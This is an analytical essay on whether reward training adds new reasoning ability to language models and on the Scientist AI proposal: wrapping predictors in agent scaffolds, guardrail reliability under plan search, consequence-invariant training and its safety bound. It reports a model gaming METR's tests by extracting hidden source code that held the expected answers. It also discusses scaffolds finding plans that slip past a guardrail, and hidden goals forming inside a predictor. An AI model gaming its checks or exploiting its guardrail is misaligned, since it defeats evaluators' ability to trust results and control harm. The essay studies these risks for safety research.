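Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether a language model learns anything new from rewards. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. For code and images, the researchers started from models that developers had already tuned in other ways, so only the mathematics results compare reward training with something close to pure prediction.

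Most tests count only a model's first attempt. Yue and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts will probably fail if tested once, but has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

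The table gives the percentage of competition problems that one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, solved before and after training with GRPO, a common algorithm. Omni-MATH is the harder set, and the training problems came from the same source.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, first attempt | Omni-MATH, within 256 | MATH500, first attempt | MATH500, within 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
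| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the model's success on the first attempt, but hardly changed which problems it could eventually solve. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the reward-trained model solved 19, all of which were among those 23. Lucky guesses explain few of the base model's successes. The researchers read its correct answers to 25 school word problems that it nearly always got wrong, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems.

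Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach, but gives it no new reasoning ability and narrows the range of problems it can solve. The claim about narrowing is the weakest of the three. After 150 training steps, the drop on Omni-MATH was about seven problems out of 821, and models trained with three of the six algorithms did slightly better than the base model within 256 attempts. A clear drop appeared only with longer training.

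### Getting the right answer first time

Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) looked for a way to get better first answers from a base model without any reward. Their method favours answers to which the model gives a high overall probability, in effect by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling the results.

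Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and the second leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. A model that writes one step at a time will begin the second way 60 per cent of the time. A common setting called low temperature sharpens each step separately. If it raises each step's probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them, the model will begin the second way 84 per cent of the time. Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers by the same amount instead makes the model begin the first way 84 per cent of the time, because 0.4⁴ is much larger than three times 0.2⁴.

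No program could list every complete answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes the answer in blocks and repeatedly rewrites it from a random point, comparing the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. This requires generating nearly nine times as much text as an ordinary answer.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 per cent of problems with ordinary sampling, 69.0 per cent at low temperature, 74.8 per cent with the new method and 78.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. The new method recovered about 87 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, and lowering the temperature recovered about two thirds. On a programming test, the new method scored 57.3 per cent and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 53.7 per cent, though that training used only mathematics problems. The new method also helped with general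 requests that have no checkable answer.

The largest gains came from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but they are weak evidence about pure prediction because the model's developers had already tuned it to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning had also lowered its programming score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent, so the version trained that way was easy to beat.

A scaffold can supply much of what rewards seem to add, which is encouraging for a proposal like Scientist AI. The extra computation would be a serious drawback for a guardrail that has to check every action, though perhaps a minor one for a scientist who asks a few questions a day. The method also relies on the model's most probable answers being right, which is often true in school mathematics but less likely where most people share the same mistake. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) builds on the method but tests it on the same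 three small models, so it is still unclear how well it would work on large ones.

### Replies to the claim that rewards add nothing new

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during reinforcement learning, while others that had been solvable no longer were. Luck may account for part of this. A model with a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 60 per cent of the time, and might succeed in the next 256 without any training. But training only on the hardest group of problems also raised overall success within 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult tests, which luck on individual problems would not explain.

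*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how better use of existing skills can make new problems solvable. A long solution works only if every step is right, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right with probability 0.8. It will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, and has a 0.4 per cent chance of solving it within 256. If practice on shorter problems raises the probability for each step to 0.95, the model will succeed on about 8 per cent of attempts, and almost certainly at least once in 256. It has learned no new kind of step, but a practically impossible problem has become fairly easy. On this account, whether rewards add ability or only bring it out matters less than it seems, because the practical effect on long problems is the same.

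Looking inside the models hasn't settled the dispute either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. They planted mistakes in chains of reasoning and trained probes to detect them from the model's internal activity. The probes worked about equally well at every stage, which suggests that training had not improved the model's grasp of what counts as a mistake. However, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, which fits poorly with the claim that rewards narrow a model's range. The share solved on the first attempt rose by only about three points, so the training may have been too mild to reveal much.

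By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but had one by the end. That is a small number, and most of the features the paper describes were already present in the base model.

Two problems with the base models affect all of these comparisons, in opposite directions. Ordinary tests can underestimate a base model because it hasn't learned to answer in the expected form. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, found that longer worked examples in the prompt generally raised base models' mathematics scores. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, so those models may have been better than their scores suggested.

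However, the base models may owe some of their ability to rewards. The developers of Qwen2.5 generated part of its pretraining data with earlier models they had tuned, in one case with reinforcement learning. A text predictor can pick up skills from such data. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, solved more problems than its own base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. Imitation would help someone who only wants a capable predictor, but this result doesn't show that the skills could have arisen without rewards. The imitator might also copy the larger model's goals.

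### Long tasks

If the chances of success at each step multiply, small gains in reliability should matter most in long tasks. The best-known measurements of performance on long tasks come from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it would be expected to complete half the time. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve relating success to task length. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

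GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite would take a person eight hours or more.

It is hard to tell how much of this growth came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The earliest models it covered, such as GPT-2, were pure text predictors, so the trend began well before developers used rewards to teach reasoning at scale. Growth seems to have sped up since 2024, around when they started doing so, and METR's more recent figure is a doubling about every four months. The timing suggests that rewards helped, but developers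 were also building larger models and better scaffolds. The paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Yue and colleagues found that greater reliability is what rewards provide.

The figures are uncertain. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. Horizons also vary between fields. They are similar for mathematics and software, but METR noted in January 2026 that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

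Some of the apparent ability may be cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Bengio expects such behaviour from training on rewards, though METR believes the wording of the prompts can also affect it.

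Rewards are also harder to use when no program can check the result. METR's next assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), included more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real research is much messier than METR's tasks, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. On his reading, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

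Scientists advised by a predictor would use it largely for this kind of judgement, such as choosing a research direction. Today's agents are weak at it, so a predictor would need less skill to match them. But these results give no reason to think it would do better.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is closer to what critics mean when they say that intelligence depends on learning by acting. It consists of simple games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Players are not told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by trying things. The score compares how many actions a system takes with how many people took when playing for the first time. To score 100 per cent, a system must complete every level about as efficiently as they did.

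The best verified score was about 0.5 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent when ARC Prize tested it in September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, a basic scaffold that is the same for every company's models. The harness gives the model all the information it needs to play, but between moves the model keeps only the notes it writes.

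With a second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, the same model scored 99.9 per cent. This scaffold keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. The run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with this scaffold. At its highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

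The title of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only partly right. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes making much the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, still far below Astra's. The games differed, so the comparison is rough, but the model clearly matters a great deal. The second scaffold contains no knowledge of the games. It mainly lets the model remember its earlier reasoning, much as a chess player would do better if they could remember the plan behind their last move.

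*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a more extensive scaffold called Schema. It has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against the moves so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games without any change to its weights. Strands Agents, which makes another scaffold, reports 99.95 per cent with Claude Opus 5, a model that scored 30.16 per cent on the official test. ARC Prize has not verified the Schema results, and when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. Even so, a difference this large suggests that much of a system's usable ability can depend on the software around the model.

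In Schema, the model describes how the game works, and the system then uses the description to plan. Scientist AI's designers also want to put the search for plans in a scaffold outside the model. However, Schema as a whole still acts to win, and the models that wrote the descriptions had learned partly from rewards, so a base model might write much worse ones. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

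### Mathematics and forecasting

Mathematical problems require only an answer, but the leading systems for solving them are not pure predictors. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and states that the model combines work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It does not say how much each contributed to the model's mathematical ability. AlphaProof also learned through reinforcement learning. These results show that a system can be extremely capable while only answering questions, but they do not show that developers could train one without rewards.

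The rewards used in mathematics may be less worrying than others. If a program compares an answer with a fixed key, the reward doesn't depend on what the answer causes in the world, which comes close to what Bengio's group would allow. But the training still favours each step of reasoning because of the result it leads to, unlike the training planned for Scientist AI's Explainer. And if a model can interfere with the program that checks its work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in some of METR's tasks, the reward does depend on what the model does to its surroundings.

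Instead of training a model with a reward, developers could have a base model propose many proofs and use a proof checker to pick out the valid ones. Success within many attempts would then be a real ability, because the user would see only a correct proof. But long proofs could require a lot of computation. A model that finds a certain proof once in 70,000 attempts would need nearly 50,000 attempts for an even chance of success. Reinforcement learning does much of that search once, during training, rather than every time someone asks a question.

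Forecasting has cleaner examples of ability without goal-seeking training, but mostly in fields like weather. Systems that forecast world events usually start from language models, most of which have already learned from rewards. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues built a system on GPT-4 that came close to the accuracy of human crowds, after further training on those of its own forecasts that beat the crowd. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning directly, rewarding a smaller model for accuracy on questions whose outcomes were already known. Neither result shows what training on prediction alone can achieve.

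Here, though, the reward and ordinary training can have the same aim. The logarithmic score from the rain-forecasting example favours honest probabilities whether developers call it a loss or a reward. A forecast can't change an event that is already over, so the incentive to influence events appears only if developers publish forecasts and later reward the system for how those forecasts turned out.

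### The missing experiment

To test the critics' claim directly, researchers would need to train predictors and agents from the same starting point. They could begin with a large body of text and measurements from before 2022, which would exclude nearly everything that reward-trained language models have written. They would then train three systems, using the same kind of network and the same total amount of computation:

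1. A predictor, which spends the whole budget on learning to predict the data.
2. An agent, which spends part of the budget on prediction and the rest on reinforcement learning in tasks that require many steps.
3. A predictor that also learns from what the agent discovered, such as proven theorems and experimental results, but not from the agent's plans or reasoning.

If the third system kept up with the agent while the first fell behind, the agent's advantage would come from the data it collected, which someone else could collect for a predictor. If both predictors fell behind, the critics would have a much stronger case that training on goals adds something data cannot replace.

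The tests should resemble the jobs people want a predictor to do. The systems could choose experiments in a simulated laboratory with hidden rules, estimate the harm from an unfamiliar agent's proposed actions, and forecast events that happened after their training data ends. When no program can check an answer, experts could grade it without knowing which system produced it. All three systems should have the same tools and the same amount of computation per question. Researchers should also put as much effort into the predictors' scaffold as into the agent's, since ARC-AGI-3 shows how misleading a poor scaffold can be.

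A test would need well over a thousand tasks to reliably detect a gap of nearly five percentage points between two systems. METR's suite has 228. If two equally good systems were each expected to solve half of those, their scores would typically differ by that much through luck alone.

The researchers would also have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes and measure how much more computation the predictor needs to match the agent. If it needs nine times as much at one billion, ten billion and a hundred billion parameters, many users might accept that for the sake of safety. If the ratio grows from nine to 90 to 900, the predictor will be impractical at the largest sizes, which matter most. LawZero's planned comparison of small models would cover only the lower end of this range, and its ordinary models would not necessarily be strong agents.

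Researchers could run a cheaper test with existing models. They could take an open model whose developer has released both the base and reward-trained versions, put each version in a scaffold like Schema, and have both play ARC-AGI-3. If the base version did nearly as well, that would be the best evidence so far that a predictor and good software can replace much of an agent's training. However, some of the base version's ability might still come from text in its training data that reward-trained models wrote.

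## If a predictor can be turned into an agent, what has been gained?

Anyone with a good enough predictor could turn it into an agent by writing a short program around it. Critics of Scientist AI once objected that a safe system offers little protection if people can so easily make it act. Bengio now sees this easy conversion as an advantage of the design, because the program could supply the planning and action that a predictor lacks.

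### How the loop works

Suppose a company's website has crashed and the company wants it running again within an hour. The program, or scaffold, repeats five steps:

1. It writes down the goal, the harm to avoid and everything that has happened so far.
2. It lists actions it could take next.
3. It asks the predictor how likely each action is to achieve the goal, and how likely it is to cause the harm.
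4. It rejects the actions that are too risky and carries out the most promising of the rest.
5. It adds the result to the record and returns to step 2.

Suppose the predictor estimates that restoring last night's backup has a 0.90 chance of success and a 0.20 chance of losing customers' orders, while repairing the database has a 0.70 chance of success and a 0.01 chance of losing orders. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the program could query the predictor for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the two outcomes are independent, that probability is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 for the backup and 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.69 for the repair. A program that used only this combined figure would therefore choose the backup, despite the one-in-five risk of losing orders. A separate limit on harm, such as 0.05, would rule out the backup, and the program would try the repair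 instead. If the repair failed because the disk was full, the program would record that, and deleting old log files might become the most promising action.

The predictor still only answers questions. But the record serves as its memory and step 4 favours some outcomes over others, so the whole system is an agent, like a language model run in a loop with tools.

In 2025, Bengio's group warned that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent with a similar loop, deliberately or by accident. The program in this loop queries Scientist AI for what an agent would do to achieve the goal, then does it. This seems riskier than querying it for the consequences of actions, because an accurate forecast of what an agent would do includes any deception the agent would use.

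### What Bengio changed in 2026

Wiblin says that, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. When he interviewed Bengio on 16 April 2026, he said he had thought non-agency was the core of the idea, and asked whether the design was more compatible with agency than people had realised.

Bengio said yes. He attributed this partly to how he had communicated the idea, which "could have been better", and said he had "focused a lot" on predictors without hidden goals. He still wants a non-agentic predictor as the foundation, and he did not call that focus a mistake. But he described an agentic Scientist AI as the next step after the guardrail. He had been working on it recently, had said little about it in public, and thought it might take years rather than months.

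He also said that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could give the agent the same kind of guarantee. In the paper that followed in July, Bengio and colleagues do not show this. They leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

The interview and the paper also differ about where the agency would be. In the interview, Bengio described a single neural network trained jointly to propose actions and estimate their harm. The paper puts any agency in scaffold code that people can inspect, or leaves it to people.

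In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments, look for information and adapt. They argue that the part that acts can be separate from the part that has to stay honest. The scaffold may use tools to answer the current question more accurately, but the results must pass through the rewriting step and serve only as information, and using the tools must not train the Predictor to steer the world. A learned component may choose the tools, but only if its success is measured by how much it improves the fit to the Predictor's training objective. For example, it could learn which database tends to settle questions about medicines, but developers could not reward it for writing emails that persuade people to reply.

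### The dilemma

If the scaffold does little more than look things up, people still have to plan and act, much as they do between Drexler's services, so the objection that a predictor would be too weak still stands. If the scaffold sets subgoals, acts for days and adapts to what happens, the system might compete with other agents. But it would then be an agent itself, and the argument that the Predictor is safe would not apply to it.

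This gap matters because the argument rests on the assumptions that serious harm would require many errors in the same direction, and that there is no reason to expect training to produce them. But a scaffold that searches for effective plans may find the errors that could cause serious harm.

Suppose 1 per cent of possible plans are harmful, and the guardrail independently misses one harmful plan in 1,000. Suppose too that harmful plans tend to be the most effective, because they ignore limits that other plans respect. If the scaffold considers 1,000 plans, about ten are harmful, and the chance that at least one gets past the guardrail is about 1 per cent. If it considers 100,000, about 1,000 are harmful, and the chance is

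1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63.

The scaffold would then probably choose a harmful plan, even though the predictor has no goals and nobody intended the result. More search makes the agent more capable, but it also makes the guardrail less reliable.

Bengio suggests joint training and uncertainty estimates as defences against an agent that exploits its guardrail. These might help here too, but a network that is wrong about a plan's harm may also be wrong about how reliable its estimate is.

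### Is a goal in code safer than a goal in weights?

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system's goals and actions should be explicit in code rather than hidden in learned weights.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a common painkiller raises the risk of kidney damage. The predictor starts with a probability of 0.30 that it does. The Explainer suggests 20 searches of three medical databases. The predictor estimates how much each would reduce the uncertainty, and the scaffold runs the best one, adds the rewritten results to the record and repeats the process. The loop stops when the probability rises above 0.95 or falls below 0.05, or after 40 searches. If the first search finds a result that is six times as likely if the drug is harmful as if it is not, the probability rises to 0.72. A second, independent result that is eight times as likely if the drug is harmful raises it to just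 over 0.95, and the loop stops.

Someone who read the code could confirm that the loop runs at most 40 searches, can access only three databases, and cannot send messages or buy anything. They could also see that the stopping rule treats both answers alike. If the programmer had removed the lower limit and made the loop prioritize searches likely to raise the probability, the reader would notice that the loop was looking for evidence against the drug.

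With a perfect predictor, even that biased loop would do little damage, because new evidence would not change the predictor's probabilities on average. If a probability starts at 0.30, its chance of ever reaching 0.95 is at most 0.30 / 0.95, or about 32 per cent, whichever searches the loop runs. But a real predictor might give too much weight to some kinds of study, and the biased loop would tend to search for those.

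The reader could check much less of the planning. The code looks only one search ahead. The Explainer generates the searches and the Predictor evaluates them, both inside neural networks. The reader can see the 20 searches on the list but not the better ones the Explainer missed.

Planning further ahead could hide even more of the reasoning from the reader. The scaffold might query the Predictor for the probability that the loop will reach a reliable answer if it runs a certain search next. To estimate this well, the Predictor would have to predict the later searches too, but the reader would see only the probability.

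An ordinary agent's goal is often readable too, because developers write it in the prompt. Bengio worries that the agent's weights may contain other goals. Moving the goal into code therefore helps only if the predictor has no goals of its own. If it has none, the written goal is the only one, and people can change it by editing a line of code.

Even a harmless written goal can lead to instrumental goals. If the loop could rent computers, renting more might improve its chance of finishing on time, and an honest predictor would report this. But nothing would push the predictor to hide the plan or understate its risks, so people could see the proposal in the record next to an honest estimate of its harm. This would be the design's main advantage over an ordinary agent.

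### Why the choice of tools matters

Readable code is much less reassuring when an agent can run any program. Franco and Gershenson (2026) proved in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no general method can predict whether such an agent will ever run a dangerous program.

The proof uses a minimal agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict what the agent will do, you have to know whether the first program finishes, and no method can determine that for every program. If designers limit the agent's memory and running time, a computer could in principle work out the answer, but every known method can take impractically long in the worst case.

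The theorem rules out a method for verifying every agent, but people can still verify particular ones. The literature loop is easy to check because it can only search, so no one has to predict which searches it will run. The theorem also applies to agents trained end to end, so it gives no reason to prefer them to wrapped predictors. It suggests giving a wrapped predictor narrow tools, but that would rule out much of the programming work that people want agents to do.

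Even a search can do harm if its wording reveals a patient's details. Ordinary code can enforce a precise rule against this. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) studies code guardrails that reject every tool call that breaks a written policy. In one set of 50 tasks, agents help airline customers, some of whom ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. Some tools had to require extra information from the agent so that the code could check the rules. This approach suits rules like "no refunds on these tickets" but not "do no serious harm", a judgment Bengio leaves to the predictor.

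Checking systems separately may also miss what happens when they interact. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees would hold for several interacting Predictors.

### What the wrapped system might lose

The July paper does not measure how a wrapped predictor would compare with an agent trained end to end. Some likely drawbacks follow from the design.

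The guardrail would interrupt many long tasks. If it blocked 1 per cent of harmless actions, it would interrupt about a third of 40-step tasks, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33. At 5 per cent, it would interrupt 87 per cent of them. Stopping halfway can also be dangerous, for example when a program has switched off a hospital's old records system but has not started the new one. Bengio and colleagues accept that an agent would need a cautious default action for when the guardrail blocks its plan.

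A limit on total risk would restrict long tasks further. If a whole task may raise the log-odds of harm by 2 and the effects add up, each of 40 steps can raise them by only 0.05 on average, which increases the odds by about 5 per cent.

The loop would also be slow. With 20 possible actions at each step, it needs estimates of success and harm for each action, plus one of the harm from doing nothing, which makes 41 queries. A 40-step task would take 1,640 queries, compared with 40 proposals for an agent that proposes one action per step. Averaging each answer over ten sampled explanations would raise the total to at least 16,400. The closest measurement comes from Karan and Du, whose scaffold increased the amount of generated text nearly ninefold, but they tested ordinary language models.

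A network that proposed only the two or three best actions would avoid most of these queries, and the agent Bengio described in the interview might work this way. But the network would then do most of the planning, so people could learn less from reading the scaffold.

The Predictor would also have a harder time learning from its own results. Within a task, it can use whatever the scaffold adds to the record. But Bengio and colleagues would let developers add the consequences of its answers to the training data only for a later run. Current agents also have trouble learning from new experience after release, as Bengio pointed out, so the bigger difference is in training. Developers can let an agent practise a task thousands of times and reinforce whatever worked, but consequence-invariant training rules this out.

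In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised a practical version of this problem. He said language models used to know a great deal but struggle to navigate a web page, and fixing this took a lot of extra training. Bengio replied that the predictor could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. It could learn from such records what each button does, but it might learn less about recovering from its own typical mistakes, because other agents may never have been in the same situations.

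Bengio nevertheless expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current systems, partly because its reasoning would have to be consistent, like the steps of a proof. Wiblin doubted this because companies would presumably be investing more in the approach if it were true. Bengio answered that companies did not really understand the approach, because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing methods. The mathematics is now public, but it does not establish that a wrapped predictor would perform as well as an agent on any task.

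## Would the predictor itself stay free of goals?

A capable predictor with hidden goals would be a failed attempt, and probably a more dangerous one than a weak predictor, because people would trust its judgements of harm. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give LawZero's reasons for hoping it can avoid this. The network starts with random weights, and a persistent goal takes so much coordination that a random network is very unlikely to have one. Training then moves the network towards an ideal predictor, which has no goals either. The difficulty is stopping the network from acquiring goals during training.

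### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause, or would cause, once people use them. The rule covers the loss, the method of adjusting the weights, and the choice of which saved version (checkpoint) to release.

Suppose a city uses the predictor to forecast floods. Under the rule, its developers could not reward it for warnings that saved lives, even in simulation. They also could not release two versions and keep whichever forecasts floods better. A forecast can help to bring about what it predicts, as when a warning leads engineers to release water from a dam, and selecting for accuracy after release would favour versions whose forecasts do this. The rule therefore excludes a good deal of ordinary product testing.

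The developers could still train the predictor to estimate how many people would evacuate if it announced an 80 per cent chance of a flood. They could choose between versions by their accuracy on the fixed training data. They could also add the flood and the evacuation to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records for the next version to explain. The predictor can therefore learn a great deal about consequences, including those of its own answers.

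Since training might favour some outcomes without any explicit reward for them, the paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically. The definition considers ways of swapping future outcomes that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Suppose a fair coin toss next year will decide which of two firms gets a contract. Swapping heads and tails turns a predictor that leans towards firm A into a mirror image that leans equally towards firm B. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the two alike, for this swap and every other. If σ is the swap and ν is the probability that one step of training turns predictor Q into Q′, then

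ν(σQ′ given σQ) = ν(Q′ given Q).

The Bayesian posterior gives the same answers after any such swap, so training towards it doesn't require favouring one outcome over its mirror image.

This symmetry rules out many goals but not all. In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts influence which way it goes. A predictor with the goal of getting the number to 5 would forecast "up" whenever it was below 5 and "down" whenever it was above. An invariant predictor can't do this, because it would have to push equally hard towards −5. But it could keep pushing the number back to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

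Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour. They argue informally that rewarding a predictor for bringing about preferred outcomes would violate it. They leave to future work exactly how the practical rule relates to the mathematical definition.

### The safety bound

Even if nobody rewards a predictor for its effects, training could produce a dangerous one by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm, compared with never answering, by more than the limit for the whole period of use. The theorem groups predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall. It then states that

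P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random. At any stage of training, the share within a band is at most C_bad times what it was before training. A trained network in any band therefore has at most a C_bad × R_shell chance of being dangerous. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that limit either.

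Suppose one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band. If training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by 100 million, the upper limit is one in ten. If training can multiply it by a billion, the limit is 1, which doesn't constrain the probability at all.

LawZero (2026) announced the result as a mathematical argument that the chance is "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, though "not an absolute guarantee". But the theorem alone doesn't show that the chance is small, because that depends on the two quantities, which the authors say nobody can compute directly in practice.

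### Why would the two quantities be small?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In the paper's example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 initially healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, a total of 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

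The paper presents this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Assuming it is very optimistic, since the same network gives all 10,000 answers. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw, such as underestimating the harm of flattery, that caused every error, the share would be at least one in a million.

An appendix makes the argument more precise by treating a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, roughly one for each possible question. Suppose there are only 1,000 dimensions, and ten of them matter for the harm. If errors are equally likely to point in any direction, those ten will contain 1 per cent of a predictor's squared error on average. If a predictor is dangerous only when they contain at least 10 per cent, the paper's formula puts the share of dangerous predictors below 10⁻³¹. But if 50 dimensions matter, the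 limit rises to about one in 30,000. The paper also acknowledges that the estimate can fail if the harmful errors are a kind that networks make easily.

The argument for a small C_bad is that training receives no signal about which predictors would do harm. But among networks with the same loss, training reaches some much more easily than others, for reasons that researchers only partly understand. If networks that plan towards goals happened to be easier to reach, training could greatly increase their share without anyone rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that such accidental correlations are possible and assume that they are limited.

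For readers who doubt that assumption, the paper has a simpler result that doesn't depend on C_bad. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the posterior, and it would then be safe if the posterior itself were safe to use behind the guardrail. But this result applies only in the limit, which a real system will never reach.

### Testing the assumptions

Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different random starting points, grouping them by loss, and having testers search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous networks in one group would refute the claim that they are rare. Researchers could also check whether anything that guides training, such as the size and direction of its adjustments, predicts which networks in a group are dangerous. If so, training might be accidentally selecting for dangerous networks. Adding random noise during training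 might weaken such a correlation, but Bengio and colleagues say its effect needs study.

Failing to find a dangerous network would prove much less. If testers examined 1,000 trained networks and found none, they could say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such networks were dangerous. To lower that bound to one in a million, they would need to test about three million networks and be able to recognise every dangerous one. The authors accept that tests alone can't certify safety and that a structural argument would also be needed. Tests on small networks are feasible, but they may be weak evidence about large ones.

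### Goal-seeking inside the network

A network trained only to predict might develop an internal process with goals of its own, sometimes called an inner optimizer. In the online discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a commenter objected that developers simply fit predictors to past observations and extrapolate. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses actions for their consequences, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

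That reply shows at most that goal-directed search can be useful for prediction. An internal search could aim at a better answer without any preference about the world, as a search for a proof does. But if a network did contain a process with preferences about the world, accurate prediction might serve those preferences for a long time, and the network's loss would look excellent.

Bengio and colleagues answer that such a process would have to show up in the Explainer's statements, or else keep making errors that helped its goal while its other answers stayed accurate. They expect predictors that make this pattern of errors to be rare in every band. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over time.

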